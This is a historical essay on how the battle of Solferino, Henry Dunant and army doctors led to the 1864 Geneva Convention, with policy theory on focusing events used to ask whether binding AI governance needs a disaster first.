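# Solferino, the Geneva Conventions and the governance of AI: does binding law need a disaster first?

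## The usual story and how to test it

Histories of the modern law of war usually begin at Solferino, a small town in northern Italy. On 24 June 1859 about 300,000 soldiers fought there, the French and their Sardinian allies against the Austrians, and thousands of wounded men were left with almost nobody to treat them. Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman travelling in the region, spent several days nursing them. In 1862 he published *A Memory of Solferino*, describing what he had seen and proposing volunteer relief societies in every country and an international agreement to protect their work. In February 1863 Dunant and four other citizens of Geneva formed the committee that became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In August 1864 the committee persuaded governments to adopt the first Geneva Convention, which obliged armies to care for wounded soldiers of either side. In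 the usual account, the whole body of law that now protects the victims of war grew from that treaty.

The Red Cross tells its own history this way. Droege, writing as its chief legal officer in *Addressing Modern-Day Armed Conflicts*, describes the battle as "prompting" both the Red Cross movement and the Convention, and the ICRC's *Solferino and the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2010) places it "at the origins" of the Geneva Conventions. Campos Posada (2025) gives general readers the same account in *How a bloody battlefield inspired a pacifist to create the Red Cross*, saying that Dunant's conviction that war needs agreed rules led to the treaty. Much of this is true, but the story combines at least three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. Separating them requires some definitions.

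### Humanitarian law and how it binds a state

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how armies fight and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in the fighting, such as civilians, prisoners and the wounded. It is separate from the law on whether a state may go to war at all, which today rests on the UN Charter. The ICRC's *What Is International Humanitarian Law?* explains that humanitarian law applies equally to all sides, regardless of who started the war or why. For example, an invader and the country it invaded both owe their prisoners food and medical care.

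Customs that restrain war are ancient. Their codification, which means turning custom or principle into written rules that states accept, began in the nineteenth century. So the usual story, even if entirely true, explains when and why governments wrote certain rules down, but not where the idea of sparing the wounded came from.

The law has two older branches. The "law of Geneva", as the ICRC defines it, protects the victims of armed conflict. The "law of The Hague" governs how belligerents may fight, including which weapons they may use. Each is named after the city where diplomats first codified it, but the names fit loosely. The Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which prohibited certain projectiles, is Hague law by subject but predates the first Hague conference by three decades. The branches stayed largely separate until 1977, when states added two protocols to the Geneva Conventions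 that included rules on the conduct of hostilities. RULAC's *International humanitarian law*, part of an online guide to the law of current conflicts, treats that as the point where the two branches merged.

A treaty binds a state in stages. Diplomats negotiate and adopt a text. A representative then signs it, which signals approval but in most cases commits the state to little. The binding step is ratification, when the authorities at home (a monarch in 1864, usually a parliament or president now) confirm that the state accepts the obligations. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, with the same effect. The treaty takes legal force on a date, or after a number of ratifications, set in its text. Twelve states signed the Geneva Convention on 22 August 1864, and it came into force ten months later.

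Many signed texts never take effect. In 1868 diplomats signed additional articles that would have extended the 1864 Convention to war at sea, but only the Netherlands and the United States ratified them. The articles never came into force, so counting signatures would wrongly record them as a success.

A practice that states generally follow and accept as law binds them even without a treaty, and in principle it binds all states. But this kind of law, known as custom, has no signing date, so it is hard to say what event came before it. A test of whether law needs a disaster therefore has to rely mainly on treaties. It measures what states commit to, not how they behave afterwards. Droege calls the lack of respect for the rules the cardinal challenge of humanitarian law, one that has existed since its conception.

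### Three claims in one story

One claim is that a single battle, Solferino, caused a single treaty, the Convention of 1864. Testing it means asking what would have happened without the battle. Europe had fought a large war in the Crimea a few years earlier, and the American Civil War was under way while Dunant's committee was meeting. If other people were already proposing protection for the wounded, or if governments had their own reasons to want it, a similar treaty might have come from somewhere else at about the same time. Solferino could still have decided the place, date and wording, which would be a real effect but a much smaller one than the usual story implies.

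A separate claim is that the Convention shaped the law that followed. The evidence is in later texts and conferences, which can show whether their drafters copied the 1864 treaty, used the institutions it left behind or worked independently of it. The answer may well differ between the two branches of that law. It is easy to imagine that the Convention led to later rules on the wounded and on prisoners, but less obvious that it led to the rules on bullets and gas.

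The boldest claim is that law of this kind generally needs a disaster. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". In his account, the League of Nations needed the First World War, the United Nations needed the Second, the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to their use in the trenches. He allows that governments can sometimes act quickly, and gives the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as his example.

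Either of these claims could be true without the other. Suppose Solferino did cause the 1864 Convention, because one gifted writer happened to be there. That would tell us very little about how treaties on other subjects come about. Or suppose Solferino made no difference, because the wars of the 1860s would have brought governments to Geneva anyway. Then the usual story would be wrong, but the general claim would look stronger.

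People who work on AI cite this history because AI has not yet caused a comparably visible disaster, and they want to know whether binding rules can come first. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that something like the Geneva Convention may come eventually, but only after "very nasty things", as with chemical weapons (RTÉ News, *Godfather of AI warns of 'battle robots' of the future*). Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, conclude that governments should have draft treaties ready for the aftermath of a crisis, while Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want an international agency set up before one happens.

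### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied how disasters change policy for some forty years, mostly within single countries. The starting point is John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda of the United States government, which he based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, gives a current summary. Kingdon pictured three streams that run through politics at the same time and mostly independently of one another:

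- **Problems:** the conditions that officials have come to see as something they ought to deal with.
- **Proposals:** the solutions that experts, officials and advocates have worked out, often years before anyone asks for them.
- **Politics:** elections, the public mood and the pressure of organised interests.

The streams usually do not meet. A recognised problem may have no workable solution, or a good solution may have no political support. A policy window is a short period in which all three streams coincide, and a change that was impossible a year earlier becomes possible. Somebody still has to join the streams, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They prepare a proposal, wait or press for an opening, and push the proposal when the opening comes.

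A disaster can open a policy window by drawing attention to a problem. Kingdon called this a focusing event, but he used the term loosely for a crisis, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland's 1997 definition, set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), is narrower. In it, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time.

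The grounding of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989 shows the parts working together. Proposals already existed, because bills on oil spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years. The spill created a problem that was hard to ignore, as television showed oil-covered animals in a famous wilderness. Public outrage changed the politics, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which had less concrete results. The accident's effects were hard to see, and the two sides of the nuclear debate already held fixed positions.

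The word "potential" in Birkland's definition matters because nobody can tell on the day how much an event will change. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to set off the mobilisation that changes an agenda, and that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, since experience of the same problem usually has to accumulate. School shootings in the United States repeatedly capture attention but do not often lead to new policy. In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) criticised his own earlier theory as too mechanical. He argued that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new policies by themselves.

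Solferino fits these definitions only in part. The battle was sudden and terribly harmful, but much of the story depends on the book Henry Dunant published three years later about his experience there as a private citizen. That is closer to Kingdon's looser sense of "focusing event", a personal experience or a symbol that catches on, which Birkland proposed to drop. Dunant looks like a textbook policy entrepreneur, since his book joined a vivid problem to a specific proposal.

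The model needs some care when applied to treaties instead of Congress. Signé describes a refinement by Nicole Herweg and others that separates the window in which an issue reaches the agenda from the window in which a government decides. A treaty needs both windows to open in many countries at once, and then each country has to ratify it. It would be surprising if shocks produced treaties more reliably than domestic laws.

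### Why a list of disasters proves little

The usual evidence that law needs a disaster is a list like Chesterman's. Wilkinson and colleagues give another: Chernobyl in 1986 and the international rules on nuclear safety, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the new regime for banks, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and clearer norms for cyberspace. Such lists are persuasive but weak evidence, because the compiler starts with the rules and looks back for a disaster. This leaves out disasters that produced no rules and rules that arrived without a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues are more careful than most, since they include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning and say that crises have not reliably produced good governance. Even so, of their three successes, only Chernobyl led to new treaties. The Basel III banking standards are an agreement among regulators with no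 legal force of their own.

In an invented example, twenty of fifty dangerous technologies or practices have caused a notorious disaster and thirty have not. Governments have made binding rules for four of the twenty and six of the thirty. The rate is one in five in both groups, so disasters make no difference here. Yet anyone who collects disasters followed by binding rules will find four dramatic examples and may well write a convincing article about them. A proper test compares how often binding rules are made in cases with a disaster and in cases without one. A list of disasters that led to rules gives neither rate.

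A fair test therefore needs four kinds of case:

| | Binding rule | No binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Shock** | The pattern in the usual story. Consistent with the claim that shocks cause law, but no proof of it. | Counts against the idea that a shock is enough. |
| **No shock** | Counts against the idea that a shock is necessary. | The hardest group to see, and the one that almost every list omits. |

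Different evidence would refute the claim that law *needs* a disaster and the claim that a disaster *brings* law. One clear treaty with no shock behind it is enough to refute the first, however many treaties did follow shocks. It would not refute the milder view, probably the one most people hold, that a shock makes binding rules much more likely. A handful of historical cases cannot establish how much more likely, but they can show which conditions were present when a shock led to law and missing when it did not.

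Whether an event counts as a shock in the grid has to depend on what the event was like and how visible it was at the time. If people call an event a shock only once a treaty has followed, the general claim becomes true by definition. The value of a successful early ban is also hard to show, because the disaster it prevented never happened.

The hardest thing to settle is how long after a disaster a treaty can still count as a response to it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, notes that large-scale chemical warfare in 1915 came before both the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Ten years is a plausible reaction time, but 78 is a stretch. With a limit that generous, almost any treaty follows some catastrophe, because the world is seldom without a war for long. Birkland, who was studying American politics, looked for the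 effects of an event within two years, though he accepts that some take much longer. The first Geneva Convention came five years after Solferino, well outside his limit, but only about two years after Dunant's book.

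## From the battle to the treaty, 1859 to 1864

Two historians have reconstructed the five years between Solferino and the Geneva Convention in detail, and they differ over how far to trust Dunant. Bugnion (2012) sat on the ICRC's governing assembly when his article, *Birth of an idea*, came out. He had joined the ICRC in 1970 and later directed its work on international law. Sánchez-Martínez (2014), in *Enemies by accident, neutral on the rebound*, argues that Dunant was the main author of the accepted story and kept revising it in his own favour. The two agree on most of the dates and disagree mostly about what Dunant was asking for and when he began to ask for it.

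### The battle and the wounded

The armies met at Solferino by mistake. The Austrians had retreated east across the river Mincio, and the French and Piedmontese expected to fight the decisive battle there. On the evening of 22 June 1859 the Austrian emperor, Francis Joseph, ordered his army back across the river to occupy the hills around Solferino. He had sent out no reconnaissance, and the French staff refused to believe an officer who had seen the Austrian columns from the tower at Solferino. So the two armies spent 23 June a few kilometres apart without knowing it, collided at daybreak on the 24th, and fought for fifteen hours. The French and Piedmontese won, but the casualties so appalled Napoleon III, the French emperor, that he sent an envoy to the Austrians the next day to end the war.

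Casualty estimates differ considerably. Bugnion gives 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded, based on medical statistics published in 1869 by the French doctor J.-C. Chenu. Another common tally has about 5,000 killed, 22,500 wounded and 11,500 missing, or roughly 39,000 men in all. Bugnion's figure for the wounded is close to that total, so it may include men whom the other tally lists as dead or missing. The missing could be prisoners, stragglers or unidentified bodies. A count of the dead on the day also leaves out men who died of their wounds in the following weeks.

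By any of these counts, the wounded overwhelmed the medical services. The French army had one doctor for every 1,000 men and four veterinary surgeons for every 1,000 horses. Its supply officers had taken the medical service's transport to carry ammunition, so some 180 doctors stayed behind, and 169 tonnes of dressings sat in the rear until the army shipped them back to France at the end of the campaign, still in sealed crates. The only French field hospital near the battlefield, in the small town of Castiglione delle Stiviere a few kilometres away, had three doctors and six assistants. The French quartermaster-general reported that the army took six days to remove 10,212 wounded men from the field. He probably did not exaggerate the delay, since his department ran the medical service and had reason to make it look shorter.

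Bugnion traces the decay of army medicine to conscription, introduced by the French Revolution. Kings who paid for each mercenary wanted him back in the ranks, but generals who could call up more conscripts had less reason to spend money on surgeons. During the long peace after 1815, armies cut their medical corps to what soldiers in barracks needed. Doctors also had no protection from capture. When an army retreated, its surgeons had to abandon their patients or be captured with them. In 1859 the French and Piedmontese locked captured Austrian doctors in the fortress at Milan, where they could not help the wounded. Of these problems, the Convention of 1864 dealt with the risk of capture.

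### Dunant at Castiglione

Henry Dunant, then 31, reached Castiglione on the day of the battle. He chaired a heavily indebted milling company in Algeria and hoped to put its case to Napoleon III in person. The plan was plausible because everyone expected long sieges of the Austrian fortresses, which would have left the emperor time for visitors. In public, Dunant gave other reasons for the trip. He told readers of *A Memory of Solferino* that he was "a mere tourist", and he later told a British audience that he had gone to Italy out of concern for the war wounded, inspired by Florence Nightingale, who had made her name nursing soldiers in the Crimean War.

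More than 9,000 wounded men arrived in the town, and over 500 of them were packed into its main church. Dunant had no medical training. For three days and nights he washed wounds, changed dressings, handed out water and noted down the last words of dying men. He sent his coachman to Brescia for cloth, fruit and tobacco. He also gathered volunteers, mostly women and girls, and urged them to care for the Austrians as they did for the French and Piedmontese. For a long time his own account was the only evidence for this, but Micheline Tripet, working in the ICRC's archives, found four letters from a watchmaker attached to the French army that support it.

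He then went to the French headquarters. He got nothing for his company, but he asked the French to release captured Austrian doctors so that they could treat the wounded, and they did. His part in that decision is uncertain, because the French army's surgeon-general had taken similar steps, and Dunant first described his own request in memoirs written more than thirty years later. The release covered only a few doctors in one campaign, but the treaty would later require the same of every army.

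Dunant was back in Geneva by 11 July, and after a few days' rest he returned to his Algerian affairs. His involvement could easily have ended there. Bugnion observes that other people showed just as much devotion to the wounded, at Solferino and elsewhere, and that nobody remembers their names. A Geneva newspaper had printed part of one of Dunant's letters to support a collection for the wounded, but he published nothing larger for more than three years.

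### The book and its two proposals

Dunant wrote *A Memory of Solferino* when his business left him time, and the printer delivered 1,600 copies in early November 1862. Four hundred were marked "Not for sale", and Dunant posted them to sovereigns, ministers, generals, writers and well-known philanthropists. In December he announced a second edition, saying that many requests had obliged him to issue it. Sánchez-Martínez found that it consisted of about a thousand leftover copies of the first printing with a new title page. A revised edition followed in February 1863.

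Dunant's book opens with a conventional account of the battle, but from sunrise on 25 June it is about the wounded. At the end, Dunant asked whether people could form relief societies in peacetime, so that trained volunteers would be ready to care for the wounded when a war began. Civilians had organised help for soldiers in earlier wars, but their committees started work after the war had broken out and dissolved when it was over. Dunant's innovation was to make the societies permanent. He also asked whether generals of different nations, who met from time to time at places such as Cologne and Châlons, might agree on "some international principle, sanctioned by a Convention inviolate in character", as a basis for the societies.

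Bugnion sees this second question as the starting point of contemporary humanitarian law. Sánchez-Martínez reads it much more narrowly. In most of Europe a private association needed the government's permission to exist, and on his reading Dunant wanted sovereigns to agree to give it all at once. Dunant's wording fits this narrower reading better. He described the agreement as a foundation for the societies, and he never proposed in the book that armies should spare hospitals, doctors or wounded men from attack and capture. That idea became the core of the treaty, but it entered the project only in September 1863.

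### Five citizens of Geneva

One copy went to Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a local charity, the Geneva Public Welfare Society. He had attended international welfare congresses in Brussels, Frankfurt and London, and knew how such meetings turned a proposal into a resolution. The book moved him, and he went to ask how Dunant planned to set up the societies, but by Moynier's account Dunant had no plan at all.

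Moynier put the idea to the society's executive on 15 December 1862. The members praised Dunant's generosity, listed the obstacles and decided that the matter was not one for them. Their decision was understandable, since their charity dealt with the affairs of one small city. But Sánchez-Martínez found only four readers, including Moynier, who had committed to any kind of action before March 1863. The other three offered a translation and two articles. If Moynier had accepted the refusal, there would have been nobody else to take the proposal forward.

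On 28 January 1863 Moynier came back with a much smaller request. An international welfare congress was due to meet in Berlin in September, and he suggested that the society submit Dunant's ideas to it and appoint a few people to draft the report. This seemed to commit the society to very little, and the executive agreed. On 9 February the society's general assembly appointed five men: Dunant, Moynier, the doctors Louis Appia and Théodore Maunoir, and General Guillaume-Henri Dufour. Dufour brought prestige, because he had commanded the federal army in the Swiss civil war of 1847 and won it in under three weeks, and the future Napoleon III had once been his officer cadet. But he was not sure that permanent relief societies, the central idea, could survive in peacetime.

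At their first meeting, on 17 February 1863, the five declared themselves a permanent international committee, with Dufour as president, Moynier as vice-president and Dunant as secretary. Their mandate was only to write a report for one congress, and they had neither sought nor received authority to continue after it. The ICRC dates from this meeting, although it did not take its present name until 1875.

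What the five said to each other that day is less certain. Dunant wrote the minutes, which were found among his papers after his death. In the last paragraph he describes himself urging governments to agree to protect everyone who helps the victims of war. Bugnion notes that no colleague supports him in the text and concludes that Dunant was probably alone on the point. Sánchez-Martínez doubts that the minutes date from 1863. For example, under 17 March they include a declaration of support that the welfare society of the neighbouring canton of Vaud did not make until 30 July. If Dunant wrote or reworked the minutes years afterwards, he may have credited himself with an idea that came later. Sánchez-Martínez presents this as reasonable doubt rather than proof. The appointment of the five is not in doubt, because the Public Welfare Society kept its own minutes.

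### The cancelled congress and the Berlin circular

The committee did little for the next five months, though Dunant placed newspaper articles that made the project sound more advanced and more popular than it was. On 25 August, Moynier told his colleagues that the organisers had cancelled the Berlin welfare congress. The committee had lost the only task anyone had given it and could reasonably have disbanded. Moynier proposed instead that it hold its own conference in Geneva, and Dunant backed him.

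The committee sent out invitations on 1 September with a draft agreement, or "concordat", on the relief societies. The invitation, which the committee reprinted in 1904 in its *Compte rendu de la Conférence internationale*, asked people who cared about the work to come and examine how far it was practicable. Neither the letter nor the draft mentioned protecting medical staff.

Dunant travelled to Berlin anyway, because a different meeting, the International Statistical Congress, was still going ahead there. Army doctors took part in it, since statistics were almost their only means of finding out which treatments worked. One of them, the Dutch army doctor Johan Basting, was a friend of Dunant's and had translated his book. Basting told the congress about the coming conference in Geneva. The chairman ruled that no vote was necessary, and the congress noted the information.

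Dunant described the occasion differently in a new circular, which he had printed in Berlin on 15 September at his own expense. He issued it in the name of the Geneva committee without consulting its other members. He claimed that the congress had unanimously adopted favourable conclusions, and on that basis he added three requests to the agenda: that governments act as patrons of the national relief committees, let the committees' people and supplies through in wartime, and proclaim the neutrality of army medical staff and of the volunteers who helped them.

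Neutrality here meant that neither side would attack or capture certain people while they cared for the wounded, not that a country was staying out of a war. Nobody knows for certain where Dunant got the idea, but it may have come from Basting.

Dunant sent the circular to the war ministers of Europe, whom the committee had not thought of inviting. Sánchez-Martínez argues that this changed the nature of the conference. A minister now learned that foreigners were about to discuss the status of his army's doctors, and since he did not know which other governments would be there, it was safer to send someone. The argument is plausible, though Portugal, Belgium, Norway and Denmark did not attend.

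Dunant went on to Dresden, Vienna, Munich, Stuttgart, Darmstadt and Karlsruhe, where the book gave him access to people and he pressed the German governments to accept the invitation. He got home on 19 October, a week before the conference. The other four committee members had learned of the circular from their mail and were indignant. As Dunant remembered it, Moynier told him drily, "We thought you were asking the impossible." It was too late to withdraw the circular, so the committee decided to ignore it.

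### The conference of October 1863

Thirty-six people gathered in Geneva on 26 October 1863. Eighteen represented fourteen governments, six represented charities, seven attended privately, and the other five made up the committee. The government delegates had instructions to listen and report back, so none could commit his state to anything, which left them free to say what they thought. Many were army doctors, and most of those had seen battle.

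The relief societies met opposition at first. Dr Rutherford, the British delegate, argued that looking after the wounded was the duty of states, and that private societies would relieve governments of too much of that responsibility. This was easier for him to say because Britain had reformed its army medical service after the Crimean War and was then the only country with a good one. The two French delegates, a deputy quartermaster-general and an army doctor named Boudier, did not want civilians on a battlefield at all. They said volunteers would break down under the hardships of a campaign and would never be in the right place, and Boudier proposed using more mules to collect the wounded.

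France had the strongest army on the continent, and its opposition could have ended the project. Maunoir answered the French claims by recalling Solferino, where the same quartermaster's department had failed badly. Basting added that Dunant had worked among the French wounded there and was offering the conference facts instead of theory. The battle therefore influenced the conference directly, as evidence against the government best placed to block the plan, and not only through the feelings that Dunant's book aroused.

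Bugnion reports that the conference then passed the committee's draft with slight editorial changes, but Sánchez-Martínez thinks the changes were larger. The delegates removed any suggestion that army medical care was inadequate, along with a clause under which civilian committees would study how to improve it in peacetime. Many officers had taken both as insults. Dropping them did the project little harm and probably helped win over the military doctors, most of whom went home as supporters.

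On the last day, the conference nearly ended without discussing neutrality. Basting asked Moynier, the chair, when he planned to take up the Berlin proposals. Moynier answered that the committee had not intended to. Basting said he feared the committee had not really understood why the delegates had come, since this subject interested governments most. He seems to have been right. The committee had avoided neutrality for fear of frightening the official delegates, but the doctors among them knew how many medical staff armies lost in battle and how little those losses achieved. Moynier gave way and soon became as keen an advocate of neutrality as Dunant. Without Basting's question, the conference would have produced a plan for charities but no basis for a treaty.

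The debate also widened the proposal. Dunant's circular had covered only the people who gave care. According to Sánchez-Martínez, the wounded were added largely because of Nicasio Landa, a Spanish army doctor, who told the conference that he could never accept immunity for surgeons unless their patients had it too. He believed a surgeon had a duty to share the fate of the men in his care. The protection of wounded soldiers, which most people would now take to be the whole purpose of the Convention, entered the project on the final day of the 1863 conference.

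The delegates adopted ten resolutions and three recommendations. The resolutions dealt with what private citizens could do themselves. Each country would have a relief committee, which would get in touch with its government, store supplies and train volunteers in peacetime. In war, volunteers would go to the battlefield only at the army's request or with its consent, and would serve under its command. They would all wear a white armlet with a red cross. For the time being, the committee in Geneva would pass messages between the national committees.

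Neutrality was a matter for governments, and the delegates did not think themselves qualified to pass resolutions on it. They therefore recommended three things to governments:

- to support the relief committees;
- to declare in wartime that hospitals, official and voluntary medical staff, local people who helped the wounded, and the wounded themselves were neutral;
- to adopt a common sign for medical staff, and a common flag for hospitals, in all armies.

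### Finding a government to call the next conference

On 15 November 1863 Moynier wrote to everyone who had attended, asking them to found committees at home and to find out whether their governments would accept an agreement on neutrality. Relief societies soon appeared in Württemberg, Oldenburg, Belgium and Prussia. Private citizens started only a few of the early ones; in most places the authorities set them up or had to approve them first. Some governments would not go as far as the recommendations. Russia wanted to keep volunteers off the battlefield, and Denmark would not guarantee the neutrality of civilians who came to help the wounded.

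On 1 February 1864 the Prussian and Austrian armies began their invasion of Denmark, in a dispute over the duchy of Schleswig. The war could have wrecked the committee's plan, because the committee needed these governments at its next conference, but it treated the war as an opportunity. On 13 March it decided to send Captain van de Velde, a Dutch officer, to the Danes, and Appia to the Prussians and Austrians. They were to help the wounded and examine whether armies were applying the October decisions, or could apply them.

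The committee published their reports that year together with two studies. In one, a Swiss army doctor named Brière described four old treaties in which enemies had agreed to protect each other's field hospitals. In the other, Maunoir wrote about the United States Sanitary Commission, a private organisation running a huge relief effort for the wounded of the American Civil War. Nobody had mentioned the commission at the October conference, which Sánchez-Martínez finds extraordinary. By the spring of 1864 the committee could use the commission as proof that volunteers could work alongside an army on a large scale.

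The committee still needed a government to call the conference, because a private body could not summon diplomats with the power to sign a treaty. Dunant, a devoted Bonapartist, thought the conference would fail without French patronage. Dufour and Moynier wanted Switzerland to send the invitations. The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, settled the question in a letter of 21 May 1864. He wrote that diplomatic custom required the Swiss government to issue the invitations because the conference would meet on Swiss soil, and he promised French support.

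That support is surprising, given how the French delegates had spoken in October. Bugnion reports that the French administration and army still opposed the plan, and thinks that Napoleon III backed it over their objections, probably because of his old tie to Dufour. This is informed guesswork, but no other explanation is obviously better. It must also have helped that a treaty about hospitals required much less of governments than limits on military spending. Napoleon III had proposed a congress of European sovereigns to restrain such spending in November 1863, and the scheme had collapsed within weeks after Britain refused to take part.

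On 6 June 1864 the Swiss government invited every government in Europe, including the Ottoman Empire, as well as the United States, Brazil and Mexico, to a conference. It enclosed a draft treaty that Moynier and Dufour had written.

### The diplomatic conference and the ten articles

Delegates of sixteen states met in Geneva's town hall from 8 to 22 August 1864. Dufour chaired the conference, and Moynier, a Swiss delegate, explained the draft. Dunant could attend only as an observer, without the right to speak or vote. The Swiss delegates reported that everyone had agreed and there had been no opposing interests to reconcile. Their report was nearly accurate. The conference adopted the draft without major alterations, according to lagen.nu's *Geneva Convention, 1864*, a page that reproduces the treaty with a short introduction.

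The only real dispute was over the volunteers. The French delegates had no authority to sign a treaty that mentioned them, while other delegates wanted their neutrality guaranteed. A treaty without France would have left out the continent's leading military power. The delegates settled the dispute by leaving volunteers out of the text. They reasoned that volunteers who followed an army would be under its discipline and would therefore count as part of its medical service, which the treaty already protected. The French could then sign, and the others could tell their relief societies that volunteers were protected. As a result, the treaty does not mention the societies that Dunant had written his book mainly to promote.

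The ten articles of the *Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded in Armies* would fit on two pages in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's English text. Article 1 requires armies to treat military hospitals and "ambulances" (then meaning field hospitals that moved with the troops) as neutral while they house sick or wounded men. A hospital loses this protection if a military force holds it. Article 2 gives the same neutrality to the people who work there, including administrators, transport staff and chaplains, while they are on duty. The best-known rule, in Article 6, requires armies to collect and care for wounded or sick soldiers "to whatever nation they may belong".

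When the enemy captures a hospital, Article 3 allows the staff to carry on treating their patients or return to their own side. When they stop work, the occupying army must hand them over at their own side's outposts. This is the opposite of what had happened to the Austrian doctors at Milan. Under Article 4 the captor keeps the equipment of a fixed hospital, but an ambulance keeps its own. Wounded prisoners who recover but can no longer serve must go home. The others may also go home, on condition that they do not fight again in the same war.

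Article 5 most closely reflects what Dunant saw at Castiglione. Inhabitants must be left free if they help the wounded, and generals must tell them so. A house where a wounded soldier is being cared for is protected. Its owner does not have to lodge troops, and pays less of whatever an occupying army demands from the district. The delegates gave civilians a practical as well as a moral reason to take in wounded men.

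Article 7 makes a red cross on a white ground the sign for flags and armlets. Only the military authorities may issue the armlets, so each army decides who on its own side can claim neutrality. Under the remaining articles, commanders-in-chief work out the details on their governments' instructions, other governments may join later, and signatories should ratify within four months.

The delegates of twelve nations signed on the last day of the conference. They had deliberately left the protocol open, so the other four states could still join. The treaty set no penalty for breaking the rules, no procedure for investigating complaints and no role for the committee in Geneva. The committee's members do not seem to have wanted a role. Bugnion cites two documents from June 1864 which show that they planned to disperse once governments had adopted the treaty.

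## How much of the 1864 Convention was owed to Solferino

Historians broadly agree on what happened between the battle and the treaty, but disagree about why. Bugnion argues that the shock of what Dunant saw in Italy gave him the ideas for the relief societies and the treaty, which the other founders of the committee helped him turn into institutions. Sánchez-Martínez argues that nobody in Dunant's circle had imagined such a treaty when they began. In this account, the Convention emerged because charity organisers, army doctors and war ministers wanted different things and kept altering one another's plans.

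The difference matters for any general claim about disasters. If Bugnion is right, a battle inspired a legal idea and the law followed from it. If Sánchez-Martínez is right, the battle inspired a proposal about nursing, and much of the legal content came from army doctors who had their own reasons to want it. Neither historian says much about why governments agreed, a question that legal scholars and a political scientist have since tried to answer.

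### One sentence in the book

Both men rest much of their case on the sentence in which Dunant hoped that generals would agree on an international principle as a basis for the relief societies. Bugnion argues from the purpose of that sentence. He reasons that volunteers could work on a battlefield only if armies recognised and respected them, so an appeal for volunteers had to include an appeal for legal protection. This fairly describes what the plan needed, but Dunant did not spell it out in the book.

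Sánchez-Martínez looks at how Dunant himself restated the idea over the next year. In a newspaper article he placed in July 1863, he asked governments to recognise and accept the committees officially. In the Berlin circular he asked each government for its "Special Protection" and "Highest Patronage". In both he was seeking permission. Sánchez-Martínez argues that even the circular's request for neutral medical staff was really a request for authorisation. That seems to go too far, because an army surgeon already had his own army's permission to be on the battlefield but lacked the enemy's.

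The July article also gives Bugnion's view slight support. Dunant wrote there that a wounded man on the ground "should be regarded as sacred", and that people had too often forgotten it. He held the moral idea months before anyone proposed it as a rule. But he wanted the committees to spread the sentiment among the populations from which armies recruited, and did not ask states to sign anything. He clearly demands legal protection for those who help the wounded in only one early document, the committee minutes whose date is in doubt.

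On balance the book contains the form of the treaty without its main rules, which other people, several of them army doctors, later supplied.

### How far the book reached

Bugnion writes that Dunant's book was a huge success. He compares it with *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Les Misérables*, and reports that sovereigns and ministers sent many messages of support. The book soon appeared in Dutch, German and Italian, and Charles Dickens printed long extracts in his magazine.

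Sánchez-Martínez went through the replies and the press and found much less. About half the people Dunant sent the book to did not answer. The rest expressed sympathy, though some strongly disagreed with the proposal. The earliest review, in January 1863, ignored the relief societies and denounced war in general, and another writer found it odd to promote an idea with a book that was not on sale. The press hardly mentioned the project before October 1863, and civilian medical journals took no interest. Sánchez-Martínez also found that the Italian translation Dunant had announced never appeared, nor did the Spanish and Arabic ones. Bugnion seems to have repeated the claim of an Italian translation without checking it.

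Despite its modest reception, the book mattered because it reached a few of the right people, including Moynier and the Dutch army doctor Basting. Its picture of abandoned men also hurt the French army by feeding a bitter quarrel over the supply department. Anonymous pamphlets appeared from the summer of 1863, and in 1864 the general who had run the department in Italy published a defence of its conduct after Solferino. The public barely noticed the proposal, and the pressure came from a small number of specialists, whereas political scientists usually expect a disaster to work by alarming the public and policymakers together.

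Dunant's false report of a unanimous vote at the Berlin statistical congress shows how the grander story took hold. When the congress next met, in Florence in 1867, its members approved two recommendations reaffirming the resolution they believed they had passed in Berlin. Sánchez-Martínez adds that a biographer, Martin Gumpert, pointed out in 1938 that the vote never took place, but admiring writers took no notice for decades.

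Institutional loyalty probably helped the legend survive. A reviewer of John F Hutchinson's *Champions of charity*, a critical history published in 1996, complained that the Red Cross issued celebratory accounts of itself and denied professional historians full access to its archives. Bugnion, though an ICRC insider, says that Dunant disguised his reason for travelling to Italy and that the support Dunant claimed in Berlin is uncertain. The two historians are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, and both are wary of claims that rest on Dunant's word alone.

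### Other people had the idea first

Armies had protected each other's hospitals long before 1864. In the eighteenth century, opposing generals customarily agreed before a battle where to put their medical posts, and both sides respected them, so that surgeons could work close to the fighting. Brière's 1864 study covered four written agreements of this kind, and in 1873 another doctor, E. Gurlt, published a list of 291, the latest from 1800.

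The laws of war therefore already contained, in scattered form, much of what the diplomats wrote down in Geneva. The philosophy was old too. Rousseau had written in 1762 that soldiers are enemies only by accident, because war is a relation between states. By 1864 almost nobody remembered where the idea came from, and Dunant was attributing it to Talleyrand, who had used it in a report to Napoleon.

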